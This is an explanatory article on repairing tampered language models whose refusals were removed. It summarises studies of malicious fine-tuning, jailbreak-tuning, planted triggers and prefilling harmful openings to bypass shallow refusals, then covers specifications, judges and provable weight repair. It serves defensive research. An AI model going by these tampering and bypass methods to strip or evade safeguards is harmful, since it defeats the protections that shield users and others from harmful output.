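# Restoring safety behavior in tampered language models by network repair

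## Tampered models and what a repair is

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train chat models to decline certain requests, such as a request for help with fraud. Anyone who can change the numbers inside a model can weaken or remove this safety behavior, on purpose or by accident, often with very little effort.

Network repair is a family of methods for fixing faults in a trained neural network while limiting what else changes. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) describes the usual problem, which is to change a network so that its outputs meet a specification on inputs where they were wrong. A specification is a checkable statement of what the network must or must not output. Much of the early work concerned small networks, including one that advises pilots on avoiding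 collisions. Repairing a chat model that has stopped refusing harmful requests is a newer problem, and it is harder because the model has billions of adjustable numbers and a prompt rarely has a single correct answer.

### Weights, logits and fine-tuning

Those adjustable numbers are the model's weights. They are arranged in layers, and each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of weights and passes the result on. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the logits in *FORGE* as $\ell = Wh$, where $h$ is the list of numbers that reaches the last layer and $W$ is that layer's weight matrix. The simplest way to generate text is to pick the token with the highest logit each time. A modest change in the weights can change which token scores highest, so that an answer opens with the first step of a recipe instead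 of an apology.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

Here $s_i$ is the model's standing instructions, $u_i$ is a user's message, and $a_i$ is the answer the trainer wants. The formula rewards any change that makes the wanted answers more probable. It has no term for preserving the model's other behavior, including refusals.

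Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer numbers. It leaves the original matrix unchanged and trains a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 correction has about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.

Refusal training is itself a kind of fine-tuning. Developers train the model on harmful requests paired with answers that decline them. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the weights to favor the kinds of answers people choose when comparing pairs. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as the model's grammar, facts and skills, not in a separate safety module, so later training on almost anything may disturb it.

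### How a model loses its safety behavior

Tampering, deliberate or not, means changing a model's weights in a way that weakens or removes its safety behavior. In malicious fine-tuning, someone trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safety. After a developer teaches the model an ordinary skill, it may refuse fewer harmful requests, and the developer may not notice. Qi and colleagues saw this with popular instruction datasets, though the loss was smaller than after malicious training. In a direct edit, someone calculates a change to chosen weight matrices and applies it without training, for instance to suppress the internal signal that accompanies a refusal. A planted trigger makes the misbehavior conditional. The model behaves normally until its input contains a certain word, theme or pattern, so an ordinary safety test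 may well miss the fault.

These categories overlap, since a trigger usually gets into a model through malicious fine-tuning or a direct edit. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes its main distinction between triggers and what it calls safety alignment drift, which needs no trigger. A model that has drifted may refuse too few harmful requests or too many harmless ones. The same attack can cause both drift and a trigger.

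Deliberate tampering is common among open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, between January 2024 and March 2026. It also found 8,164 compressed copies. Both are counts of repositories sorted by an AI classifier, so they are approximate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the original developer cannot oversee or control what people do with downloaded weights.

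### Measuring the loss

Researchers usually measure a model's safety by its refusal rate, the share of test prompts it declines to answer, or its attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts it answers harmfully. The two rates may not add up to 100% on the same harmful prompts, because a model can ramble without refusing or helping. Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, is important for repair because a model that declines everything is useless despite its perfect refusal rate.

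Papers differ in how they judge the answers. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and reported the share that got a 5. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took a majority vote among three AI judges on the answers to 1,900 unsafe questions. Percentages from different papers are therefore only loosely comparable.

### From ten examples to TamperBench

Qi and colleagues drew attention to the problem in October 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, for under 20 cents. On 330 harmful instructions not in the training examples, the share of answers given the worst grade rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with fifty. The ten-example run took only five weight updates. Qi and colleagues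 concluded that the safety training of the time made relatively superficial changes to a model.

Newer models have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 13 unsafe examples, one for each category of harm, was enough to make three of four recent open-weight models much less safe. The fourth, Google's Gemma 2, resisted this kind of fine-tuning but not every kind.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader test. It exposed 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion weights, to nine threats. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had already hardened. Four of the threats were full fine-tuning and LoRA, each on harmless and on harmful data. A fifth used harmful data in several languages. Three were forms of "jailbreak-tuning", which trains a model to comply with a particular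 kind of manipulative prompt. The last disturbed the model's internal signals while it ran, without changing its weights.

For each pairing of model and threat, Hossain and colleagues searched 40 configurations. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search finds models that comply with every request but can no longer do much. In one unrestricted run, for example, Qwen3-8B's score dropped from 59% to 18%.

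The benchmark grades each answer for harm from 0 to 1, based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. The worst-case average exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models, and ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. The choice of malicious method made little difference. Across models, the most effective jailbreak-tuning averaged 0.84, full fine-tuning on harmful data 0.82, and LoRA on harmful data 0.81. Larger models did no better in more limited trials, where harmful LoRA brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

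Hardening the models before tampering did little. The most effective of the five hardened versions lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. However, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro even before it was tampered with, compared with roughly 45% for the unhardened model.

These are worst cases, which assume an attacker with full access and the patience to search. At least one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, already scored 0.64 before any tampering. The results give little idea of how much safety a typical developer loses by accident, but they suggest that prevention alone will not be enough for open-weight models, which is the practical reason to learn how to repair them.

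### Why not reload the original?

If a clean copy of the original model exists and nobody needs what the fine-tuning added, reloading that copy is the best fix. It takes little effort and restores the original model exactly. Often, though, the owner has paid for the fine-tuning and wants to keep the skill. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method designed for this situation. Its stated aim is to restore safety while "avoiding full reversion".

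The original model may also be unavailable because the company has retired it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, for example, listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-3.5 Turbo and its fine-tuned versions. Customers of a service like this never hold the weights, so only the company could repair them.

In other cases nobody knows what the tampering changed, or even which model it started from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the records of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face and found that 29.6% named a base model and only 7.1% declared their training data. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) surveyed people who publish or use such models, and they cited undocumented base models more often than any other obstacle to tracing a model's origins.

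Repair does not help against people who want a model without safeguards. Hossain and colleagues make the related point that fixing a tampered model requires control over it, which the developer of an open-weight model does not have over other people's copies. The likely users of repair are companies whose own fine-tuning went wrong and services that host models from strangers. Zhang and colleagues, who have hosting services in mind, use "realignment" to mean any method of restoring the safety behavior a model had before tampering. This includes reloading the original model, which is not a repair.

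### What the repairer has to work with

The most useful thing a repairer can have is a reference model, an untampered or specially aligned checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to compare with the tampered one. A base model, saved before the developer added chat and safety training, is less useful by itself because it never learned to refuse reliably, but comparing it with an aligned version shows roughly what alignment changed. Papers use the term "base model" inconsistently. Bach and colleagues, for instance, use it for the safe chat model that existed before task-specific fine-tuning.

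Many repairers have neither, but can collect safety examples, which pair harmful prompts with suitable refusals and harmless prompts with good answers. These examples may repair much of the damage if it was accidental, since *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that the safety loss from harmless fine-tuning was highly reversible.

A repairer may also know something about the tampering itself, such as the method, the data or the layers involved. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studies the hard case in which the repairer has neither the original weights nor any information about the edit. Restoring the model's original answers was still feasible, but the edits had changed individual facts, not removed refusals.

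### The three parts of a repair

A repair has a requirement, a preservation condition and a limit on change, whatever the repairer has to work with. The requirement is what the repair must achieve, for example that the model refuses a given list of harmful prompts. The preservation condition is what must stay the same, such as the model's answers to medical questions. The limit is how far the weights may change.

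Hsu and colleagues, who repair biased and toxic text rather than lost refusals, ask for new weights that reduce a bias score, keep harmless generation intact and stay within a set distance of the old weights. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.) Bach and colleagues write the first two parts as a constrained optimization:

$$\max_{\theta}\ L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \le L_{\text{retain}}(\theta_{\text{tuned}}) + \epsilon$$

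The loss $L$ is high when the model gives a text a low probability. The repair raises the loss on harmful texts (the "forget" set) as far as it can, while letting the loss on useful texts (the "retain" set) rise no more than $\epsilon$ above its value in the fine-tuned model $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$. The repair sets $\epsilon$ to 0.1 by default and scales each update to control how far the weights move.

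*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines a minimal repair as one that changes the weights as little as possible, by whatever measure of size the user picks. But *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) points out that staying close to the old weights does not guarantee the old performance on all inputs, and even one altered weight can affect a network's outputs everywhere. The preservation condition protects only the inputs that somebody thought to include. For all other inputs, the limit on weight change is the only safeguard, and it is a loose one.

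### Retraining, verification and filters

Ordinary retraining aims to meet the requirement but does little to control its effects on other behavior. For example, in *WARP* (2026), a study of text classifiers, fine-tuning a whole layer corrected 100% of the faulty examples used in training but was the least robust to new attacks of all the methods compared. The boundary between retraining and repair is not sharp, however, because a short round of retraining with explicit safeguards for other behavior can reasonably count as a repair.

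Verification tests or proves whether a model meets a requirement. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (2022) notes that verification leaves open what to do when the model fails. Repair is the next step, and the repaired model then needs to be verified too.

An output filter is a separate program that checks a model's answers and blocks the bad ones. It can protect a service without changing the weights, but anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. A repair changes the weights themselves, so anyone who obtains them also gets the repair, although they can tamper with the weights again.

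## Specifying what a repair must achieve

A repair's specification must be precise enough for a program to check, and anything it leaves out may stay broken. Every specification also needs an oracle, a procedure that decides whether a given output meets it. Some oracles are much harder to build than others.

Suppose a tampered model now answers "How do I make a forgery of my landlord's signature?", which it used to decline. People can ask for the same thing in other words, such as "I need a letter to look as if my landlord signed it. Any tips?" A repaired model should decline both. It should still answer "How do I spot a forgery of my landlord's signature?", which differs from the original question by one word.

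### A required next token on listed prompts

The narrowest kind of specification lists some prompts and names the token that must follow each one. The wanted token has to beat its strongest competitor by at least a margin $\gamma$:

$$\ell_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{c \neq y_i} \ell_c(x_i) \ \ge\ \gamma \quad \text{for every } (x_i, y_i) \text{ in the repair set}$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $y_i$ is the wanted token, and $\ell_c(x_i)$ is the logit of token $c$ after that prompt. The left-hand side is the logit gap. *WARP* uses this constraint for text classifiers, where $y_i$ is one of a few labels. For a chat model, $y_i$ could be the "I" that begins "I cannot". The oracle only subtracts one number from another, so the check is quick and unambiguous.

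If the list contains the "make a forgery" question, a model that replies "Sure" to it violates this specification. The specification does not cover the request about the letter. It also does not protect the "spot a forgery" question, and a weight change that makes "I" more likely after one question may well do the same after the other. "I" can also begin a compliant reply, such as "I can help with that". A repairer can avoid this problem by fixing several tokens in a row, with one constraint for each position, but then the specification requires one particular refusal when hundreds of others would do.

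### Refusals that are only a few tokens deep

Even a perfectly worded refusal at the start of an answer is weak evidence about the rest of it. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a follow-up to the ten-example fine-tuning study described earlier, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then started the answers of the base model, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. The base model had presumably learned from ordinary text that people who begin by apologizing seldom go on to give instructions.

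Safety training can therefore take a shortcut. It can make a few refusal openings very likely and leave the model otherwise much as it was, which Qi and colleagues call shallow safety alignment. Their argument is easiest to see as a product of probabilities. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$:

$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x) \times \pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

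If training pushes the first factor to zero, the harmful answer has zero probability even when the second factor equals one. Testing the model only by asking the question will therefore reveal no problem. But the model has not learned what to do after $h_1$, and it will produce the rest of the harmful answer once something gets it past that token.

When Qi and colleagues began Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of the results were harmful, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Anyone running an open-weight model can start its answers this way, and random sampling can also produce an opening that isn't a refusal.

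The same study compared the next-token probabilities of aligned and base models at each position of a harmful answer and found that they differed most over the first few tokens. Harmful fine-tuning also changed the probabilities most at those positions, which helps explain why so few training steps can undo a model's safety behavior. A repair that restores only the probabilities of the opening tokens would bring back the same easily undone safety behavior.

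A better requirement applies at every depth up to some limit $C$. After the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer, the model should be unlikely to carry on:

$$\pi_\theta(h_{>k} \mid x, h_{\le k}) \ \le\ \eta \quad \text{for every } k = 0, 1, \dots, C$$

Taken literally, this requirement is still too easy to satisfy, because any exact long text has a tiny probability and the model could continue with different harmful words. Qi and colleagues instead trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 refusal examples, many of which begin with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. When given the first 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model gave harmful answers in only 2.8% to 4.5% of cases. An oracle for this behavior has to recognize a refusal that begins partway through an answer, which is harder than checking for "I cannot" at the start.

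*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method did. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals still indicate harm deep into a harmful answer, and that they are clearest when researchers insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn. A specification could in principle constrain those signals as well as the text.

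A repair may also need to target points other than the opening of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which still describes current alignment as shallow, trains models to assess a request and commit to a decision before they reply. In these models, the differences between the aligned and unaligned versions peak near the token that states the decision. Overwriting that decision made replies safer or less safe, so this approach also has a sensitive point. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that models are vulnerable to more than attacks on the opening, and that they need to be able to recover at any stage of an answer.

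### A constraint on a whole region of inputs

A list of prompts covers isolated points. A broader specification covers every point in a continuous region. This makes sense for a language model because the model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the requirement can apply to all embeddings within a certain range. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, write the removal of a skill $A$ as:

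$$g_A(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } x \in R$$

Here $g$ is the edited model, $g_A$ is an output that is positive when the model shows the skill, and $R$ is the region. Preserving another skill means that similar claims hold for that skill's own regions.

The oracle must decide whether any point in $R$ breaks the rule, and sampling cannot settle this. Uddin and colleagues built an edited model that passed tests at 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs, but a solver then found a counterexample in a narrow gap between two neighboring grid points. The oracle therefore has to prove that no counterexample exists, which researchers have managed only for small networks.

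A region around the "make a forgery" question would cover slight numerical disturbances and perhaps the swap of a word for a close synonym. It would not cover the request about the letter, which has a different number of tokens in a different order. Most points in the region match no text, so much of the effort goes into inputs that nobody can type. Enlarging the region is risky because the "make" and "spot" questions differ by only that word. If the region for refusals overlaps the region for helpful answers, the specification requires both responses to the same input, and no weights can satisfy it.

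*WARP* instead defines its regions around the inputs to the repaired layer. This makes the mathematics easier but leaves it unclear which rewordings a region covers.

### A bound on failures over a distribution of prompts

Another option is to accept that some failures will happen and limit how often:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D,\ a \sim f_\theta(x)}\big[\,J(x, a) = 0\,\big] \ \le\ p$$

The prompt $x$ comes from a distribution $D$, the model $f_\theta$ generates the answer $a$, and the oracle $J$ returns 1 if the answer is acceptable and 0 otherwise. The oracle has to evaluate free text, but it can evaluate one sampled answer at a time.

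This form covers the request about the letter, along with thousands of other wordings, as long as $D$ produces them. However, it bounds only the average, so a model can meet the bound while consistently failing on one wording. If the letter wording makes up 0.5% of $D$, the model can comply with it every time and still meet a limit of 1%. The bound also doesn't cover wordings that $D$ never produces, including any secret trigger that nobody thought to put in.

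The specification must also define $D$ exactly. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language for this purpose. A Lumos program describes how to build one random test case from a graph whose nodes hold pieces of text and whose edges connect related nodes. Running the program many times from the same starting state gives independent samples from a single distribution, which the statistics require.

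One program covers the safety of three-turn conversations and encodes a specification from earlier research. Each node holds a question that invites a harmful answer, and edges connect questions with similar meanings. The program works as follows:

1. It picks a question at random, then one of its neighbors, then a neighbor of that neighbor, without repeats. The programmer can give some questions more weight than others.
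2. It sends the opening question to the model. It then sends each later question together with the whole conversation so far.
3. A separate judge marks each of the three answers $r_1, r_2, r_3$ as safe or unsafe. The run succeeds only if $J(r_1) = J(r_2) = J(r_3) = 1$.
4. After $n$ runs, Lumos converts the number of successes into an interval that should contain the true success rate, with a confidence level that the programmer chooses.

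In a graph like this, wordings of the forgery request would be neighbors, so a conversation could move from one to another. A variant of the program adapts to the model's behavior, moving to a question further from the harmful goal after a refusal and to a closer one after compliance. Because the distribution is a short program, other people can read it and object to it, which is difficult with an undocumented set of test prompts.

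Chaudhary and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion weights on ten privacy specifications, each with 50 prompts. Each prompt starts with a randomly assembled preamble that pushes the model to comply, then asks it to fill in a person's email address from the Enron email collection. On average, the model had at least a 24% chance of revealing private information. The researchers calculated this figure with BEAVER, a tool that bounds the probability of a violation across all the outputs a model could give to a prompt. When they instead sampled one answer per prompt, the same model kept the information private an estimated 94% to 99% of the time. A specification therefore has to state whether it covers the answers a model normally gives or every answer it could give.

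### Agreement with a reference model

The broadest form compares the repaired model with two existing models. On prompts where safety has to return, it should behave like the untampered reference model. On all other prompts, it should behave like the tampered model, which has the skills the owner wants to keep:

$$
\begin{aligned}
D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) &\le \epsilon \quad \text{for } x \in H \\
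D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{tam}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) &\le \epsilon \quad \text{for } x \notin H
\end{aligned}
$$

$H$ is the set of prompts on which the reference model should prevail, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of an answer before position $t$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical.

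The oracle only has to check whether a prompt belongs to $H$ and then do arithmetic, without judging whether an answer is harmful. Wrongly leaving a prompt out of $H$ is probably worse than wrongly including one. If someone wrongly puts the "spot a forgery" question in $H$, the repaired model will answer it as the reference model would, which is probably fine. If someone leaves out the request about the letter, the specification requires the repaired model to keep helping with the forgery. It therefore makes sense to define $H$ broadly, though the repaired model will lose any new skill that falls inside it.

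The choice of $y$ is just as important. If the repairer compares the models only on the reference model's own refusals, the check barely tests what happens after a harmful opening, and the shallow-refusal problem returns. The comparison should also include partial harmful answers.

### A proof needs a yes or a no

Proving that a model meets a specification requires a decidable property, one for which a fixed procedure always returns yes or no. Whether the gap is at least 2 is decidable, but whether an answer is harmful is a judgment on which reasonable people disagree. Uddin and colleagues warn that their guarantees assume a decidable specification of the skill to remove, which real-world harms may not have.

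OpenAI's experience with the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, shows how hard it is to write such a specification. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the meaning of "helpful and safe" as "extremely context-dependent" and value-laden, and says that "be honest" is a good value but "not a complete decision procedure". OpenAI wants its rules to be clear enough for two readers to agree on whether an answer to a realistic prompt is acceptable, while allowing for judgment calls in marginal cases. This standard is reasonable for people but poorly suited to a solver, because a search for counterexamples will lead directly to those marginal cases.

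The revision of October 29, 2026 relies more on judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document reorganized around five values and says that models should "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how past conversations and memories should inform the model's view of what someone wants. An oracle given only one prompt and one answer lacks some of that evidence. If earlier messages show that the user is making a prop letter for a school play, helping with the landlord's signature might be acceptable.

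Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them "philosophically and practically similar", with the new one still made up of principles and rules of action. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that firm limits remain where OpenAI considers them necessary to protect people, while most other rules are defaults that users and developers can change. The firm limits are the natural place to start a formal specification.

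Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. This may be the bigger problem for anyone building an oracle, since examples would help most with those cases. The rules also change, so a model repaired to match one version could fail to match the next.

### Proxies, judges and reference models

One response is to replace "harmful" with a narrower criterion that a program can check. This works well when the harm consists of specific text, such as a certain email address. It works less well for advice. The adaptive Lumos program checks for compliance by looking for typical refusal phrases, but a model can produce one of those and then give harmful instructions.

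A proxy can also be exact and still open to dispute. In another Lumos specification, a program shows a vision-language model simulated images of a clear road and asks whether a right turn is possible. The correct answer is always "yes". Qwen2-VL got about 83% right in clear weather but only 6% in heavy rain, which Chaudhary and colleagues treat as a critical safety failure. Yet in the failure they show, the model advises against turning because visibility is poor, and some driving instructors would agree. The statistics are sound, but they measure how often the model answers "yes", which may not be the same as how safely it answers.

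A second response is to use another AI model as a judge and measure its mistakes. Such a judge can handle paraphrases, context and refusals in any wording. Lumos requires that the judge keep no memory between runs and that its behavior not change during the test. A commercial model would break the second condition if its owner updated it halfway through. The interval that Lumos reports accounts for chance in the choice of prompts but not for the judge's errors. Chaudhary and colleagues call the design of flawless judges for subjective properties an open problem.

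The effect of a judge's mistakes is easy to calculate. If the true rate of harmful answers is $p$, and the judge misses a share $\beta$ of them and wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of acceptable answers, the rate it reports will on average be:

$$q = (1 - \beta)\,p + \alpha\,(1 - p)$$

A judge that misses 20% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones would report a failure rate of 2.0% for a perfect model and 2.4% for a model that gives a harmful answer once in every 200 prompts. Telling these models apart requires a very accurate estimate of the false-flag rate $\alpha$, measured on the repaired model's own answers because a judge may make different mistakes on a different model. Measuring $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also requires human labels, and people disagree about what counts as harmful. Judges are therefore good at detecting large failures but poor at confirming that small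 ones are gone.

The third response is to use the reference model as the standard. Nobody then has to define harm, because the reference model's behavior already reflects its developer's many decisions about borderline requests, and a computer can check whether the repaired model's probabilities match the reference model's. This standard also fits the purpose of realignment.

However, the reference model may be flawed. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers more than half the time after a 40-token harmful opening, so a faithful restoration would do the same. The measure can also be too strict, since "I can't help with that" and "Sorry, no" are equally good refusals with very different token probabilities. Many repairers also don't have a reference model.

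Where a clean checkpoint exists, it is probably the best main standard for a repair, because it specifies thousands of small behaviors that no one would want to write out. It still needs to be supplemented with exact proxies for the few outputs that must never appear, and with a judge with known error rates to look for faults that the checkpoint shares with the repaired model.

### What the repair must leave alone

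Preservation is the other half of the specification, since a model that refuses every request would meet most of the safety requirements above. For a tampered chat model, it has three parts: the skill that the fine-tuning added, general ability, and a willingness to answer harmless requests. A simple version sets a limit for each:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S_{\text{skill}}(\theta') &\ge S_{\text{skill}}(\theta_{\text{tam}}) - \epsilon_1 \\
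S_{\text{general}}(\theta') &\ge S_{\text{general}}(\theta_{\text{tam}}) - \epsilon_2 \\
\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{harmless}}}\big[\,f_{\theta'}(x) \text{ is a refusal}\,\big] &\le \rho
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\theta'$ stands for the repaired weights, $\theta_{\text{tam}}$ for the tampered ones, and $S$ for a test score. Scores are easy to check, but they are averages, so a repair can make some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct without visibly changing the score.

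A stricter version protects individual outputs. *WARP* requires the model to keep its current label, with a margin, on every input in a preservation set (the "remain set"). For free text, Qi and colleagues had the original Llama-2-7B-Chat answer a set of harmless instructions, then mixed those answers into the refusal training so that the model would keep giving them. After this training, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

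A model seems able to learn a new skill and keep its old refusals, at least for some skills. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with a penalty for departing from the aligned model, strongest on the first five tokens of each answer. The penalty was meant to prevent damage rather than repair it, but the experiment tested the same combination of goals. On a task that involves writing database queries, the model scored 98.5 with the penalty and 99.1 without it, while its attack success rate was 3.2% instead of 15.4%. The tradeoff was worse on a set of school math problems, where accuracy was 37.4% with the penalty and 41.7% without it. The penalty could do little to improve safety there because ordinary fine-tuning had raised the attack success rate to only 3.3%.

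Over-refusal needs a different baseline from the other two. The tampered model is the right baseline for the new skill, since no other model has it. But tampering can also make a model refuse harmless requests, and a specification that preserves the tampered model's behavior on those requests would preserve the fault. *WARP*'s constraint has the same weakness in principle, because it makes the model keep its current label whether or not that label is correct. For refusals, the reference model or a set of harmless prompts that people have checked is a safer baseline.

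The preservation set should include harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones. Recipes and history questions would not reveal that the model has started to refuse anything containing the word "forgery", but the "spot a forgery" question would.

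## Computing a repair that is proved correct

Once a specification is precise enough for a program to check, a computer can search for weights that meet it. Ordinary training also searches for weights, but it stops when the results look good enough. A provable repair includes a proof that the new network meets the specification on every listed input, or at every point in a region. Most examples so far involve networks much smaller than a chat model.

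### The repair problem

Refaeli and Katz (2021), in *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks*, describe repair as a search for the smallest change $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_x\,N_{\theta+\delta}(x) \le b_x \quad \text{for every } x \in S$$

$N$ is the network and $S$ is the set of inputs. $A_x$ and $b_x$ express the requirements for input $x$ as linear inequalities on the outputs. For example, the requirement that the refusal token beat every other token by at least 2 becomes one inequality for each competing token. Preservation conditions also fit this form, because $S$ can include harmless prompts on which the model must keep complying. $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change, and the user chooses how to measure it. If the specification covers a region, $S$ is infinite, and so is the number of constraints.

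The difficulty comes from the activation functions, the nonlinear steps between layers. The most common one in this research, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, which makes the effect of changing an inner weight irregular. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, by Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur, notes that repairing even one layer is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

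Repairing a whole region looks harder still, because the weights must work for every input in it. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) analyzes a version that limits how many weights may change. It places the problem in one complexity class if the new weights must come from a finite grid, and in a different class if they can be any real numbers. Both results are upper limits on the difficulty, and the paper conjectures that they are exact. The distinction matters in practice because repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the answer. A proof about the unrounded weights does not automatically cover the rounded ones, and people often run language models with heavily rounded weights.

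### A worked example with three weights

The last layer of a network is much easier to repair than the others because its outputs are weighted sums, which makes every requirement a linear inequality in the weights.

Suppose a chat model's last layer receives three features, which equal 1 if the prompt mentions a signature, a letter and forgery, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The refusal score minus the compliance score is a weighted sum of these features, and the model refuses when this difference is positive. Tampering has left the weights at $(-1, -2, 0)$, so mentioning forgery no longer affects the difference. The repairer lists the first three prompts below but doesn't think of the fourth.

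| Prompt | Features | Gap before | Required gap | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I forge my landlord's signature?" (harmful) | (1, 0, 1) | −1 | at least +1 | +1 |
| "How do I forge a letter from my landlord?" (harmful) | (0, 1, 1) | −2 | at least +1 | +1 |
| "Where does my signature go on a letter?" (harmless) | (1, 1, 0) | −3 | at most −1 | −4/3 |
| "How do I spot a forged signature on a letter?" (harmless) | (1, 1, 1) | −3 | not listed | +1/3 |

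The change $\Delta$ must raise the first gap by at least 2 and the second by at least 3, and it may raise the third by at most 2:

$$\Delta_1 + \Delta_3 \ge 2, \qquad \Delta_2 + \Delta_3 \ge 3, \qquad \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 \le 2$$

The least-squares repair is the change $\Delta$ with the smallest sum of squares. If the first two conditions hold exactly and the third entry of $\Delta$ is $t$, then $\Delta = (2-t,\ 3-t,\ t)$. The sum of squares is smallest at $t = 5/3$, which gives $\Delta = (1/3,\ 4/3,\ 5/3)$. This repair also satisfies the third condition, since $1/3 + 4/3 = 5/3$ is below 2.

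Three lines of arithmetic prove the repair correct for the listed prompts. However, the three changes add up to 10/3, which raises the gap for the fourth prompt from −3 to +1/3, so the model now refuses to help someone spot a forgery. The proof doesn't rule this out because the fourth prompt wasn't on the list.

Adding the fourth prompt to the preservation set, with a required gap of at most −1, changes the least-squares repair to $(-1, 0, 3)$, which meets all four requirements.

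Some lists have no solution. "How do I forge a signature on a letter?" is harmful, but it has the same features as the harmless question about spotting a forged signature. No weights on these three features can make the model refuse one and answer the other. The repairer would have to change an earlier layer so that the two prompts have different features at the last layer.

### Decoupled networks

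Earlier layers are harder to repair because changing a weight there can affect both the slopes of the straight pieces that make up the network's graph and where those pieces start. Sotoudeh and Thakur show this with a network that has one input and one output. Changing a single weight from 1 to 2 alters the slope of the piece that starts at $x = 1$ and moves its start to $x = 0.5$. Because an input can move from one piece to another as a weight changes, the output does not change linearly with the weight.

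Their solution is to separate the two jobs:

1. Copy the network into two channels with identical weights. The activation channel runs as usual and decides which units are on. The value channel computes the output, but it takes its on-off decisions from the activation channel. At this point the double network gives exactly the same outputs as the original.
2. Pick one layer and change its weights in the value channel only. The on-off decisions stay the same, so the output for any given input $x$ is now exactly linear in the change: $N'(x) = N(x) + J_x\Delta$. Here $J_x$, the Jacobian, lists how much each output moves per unit of change in each weight.
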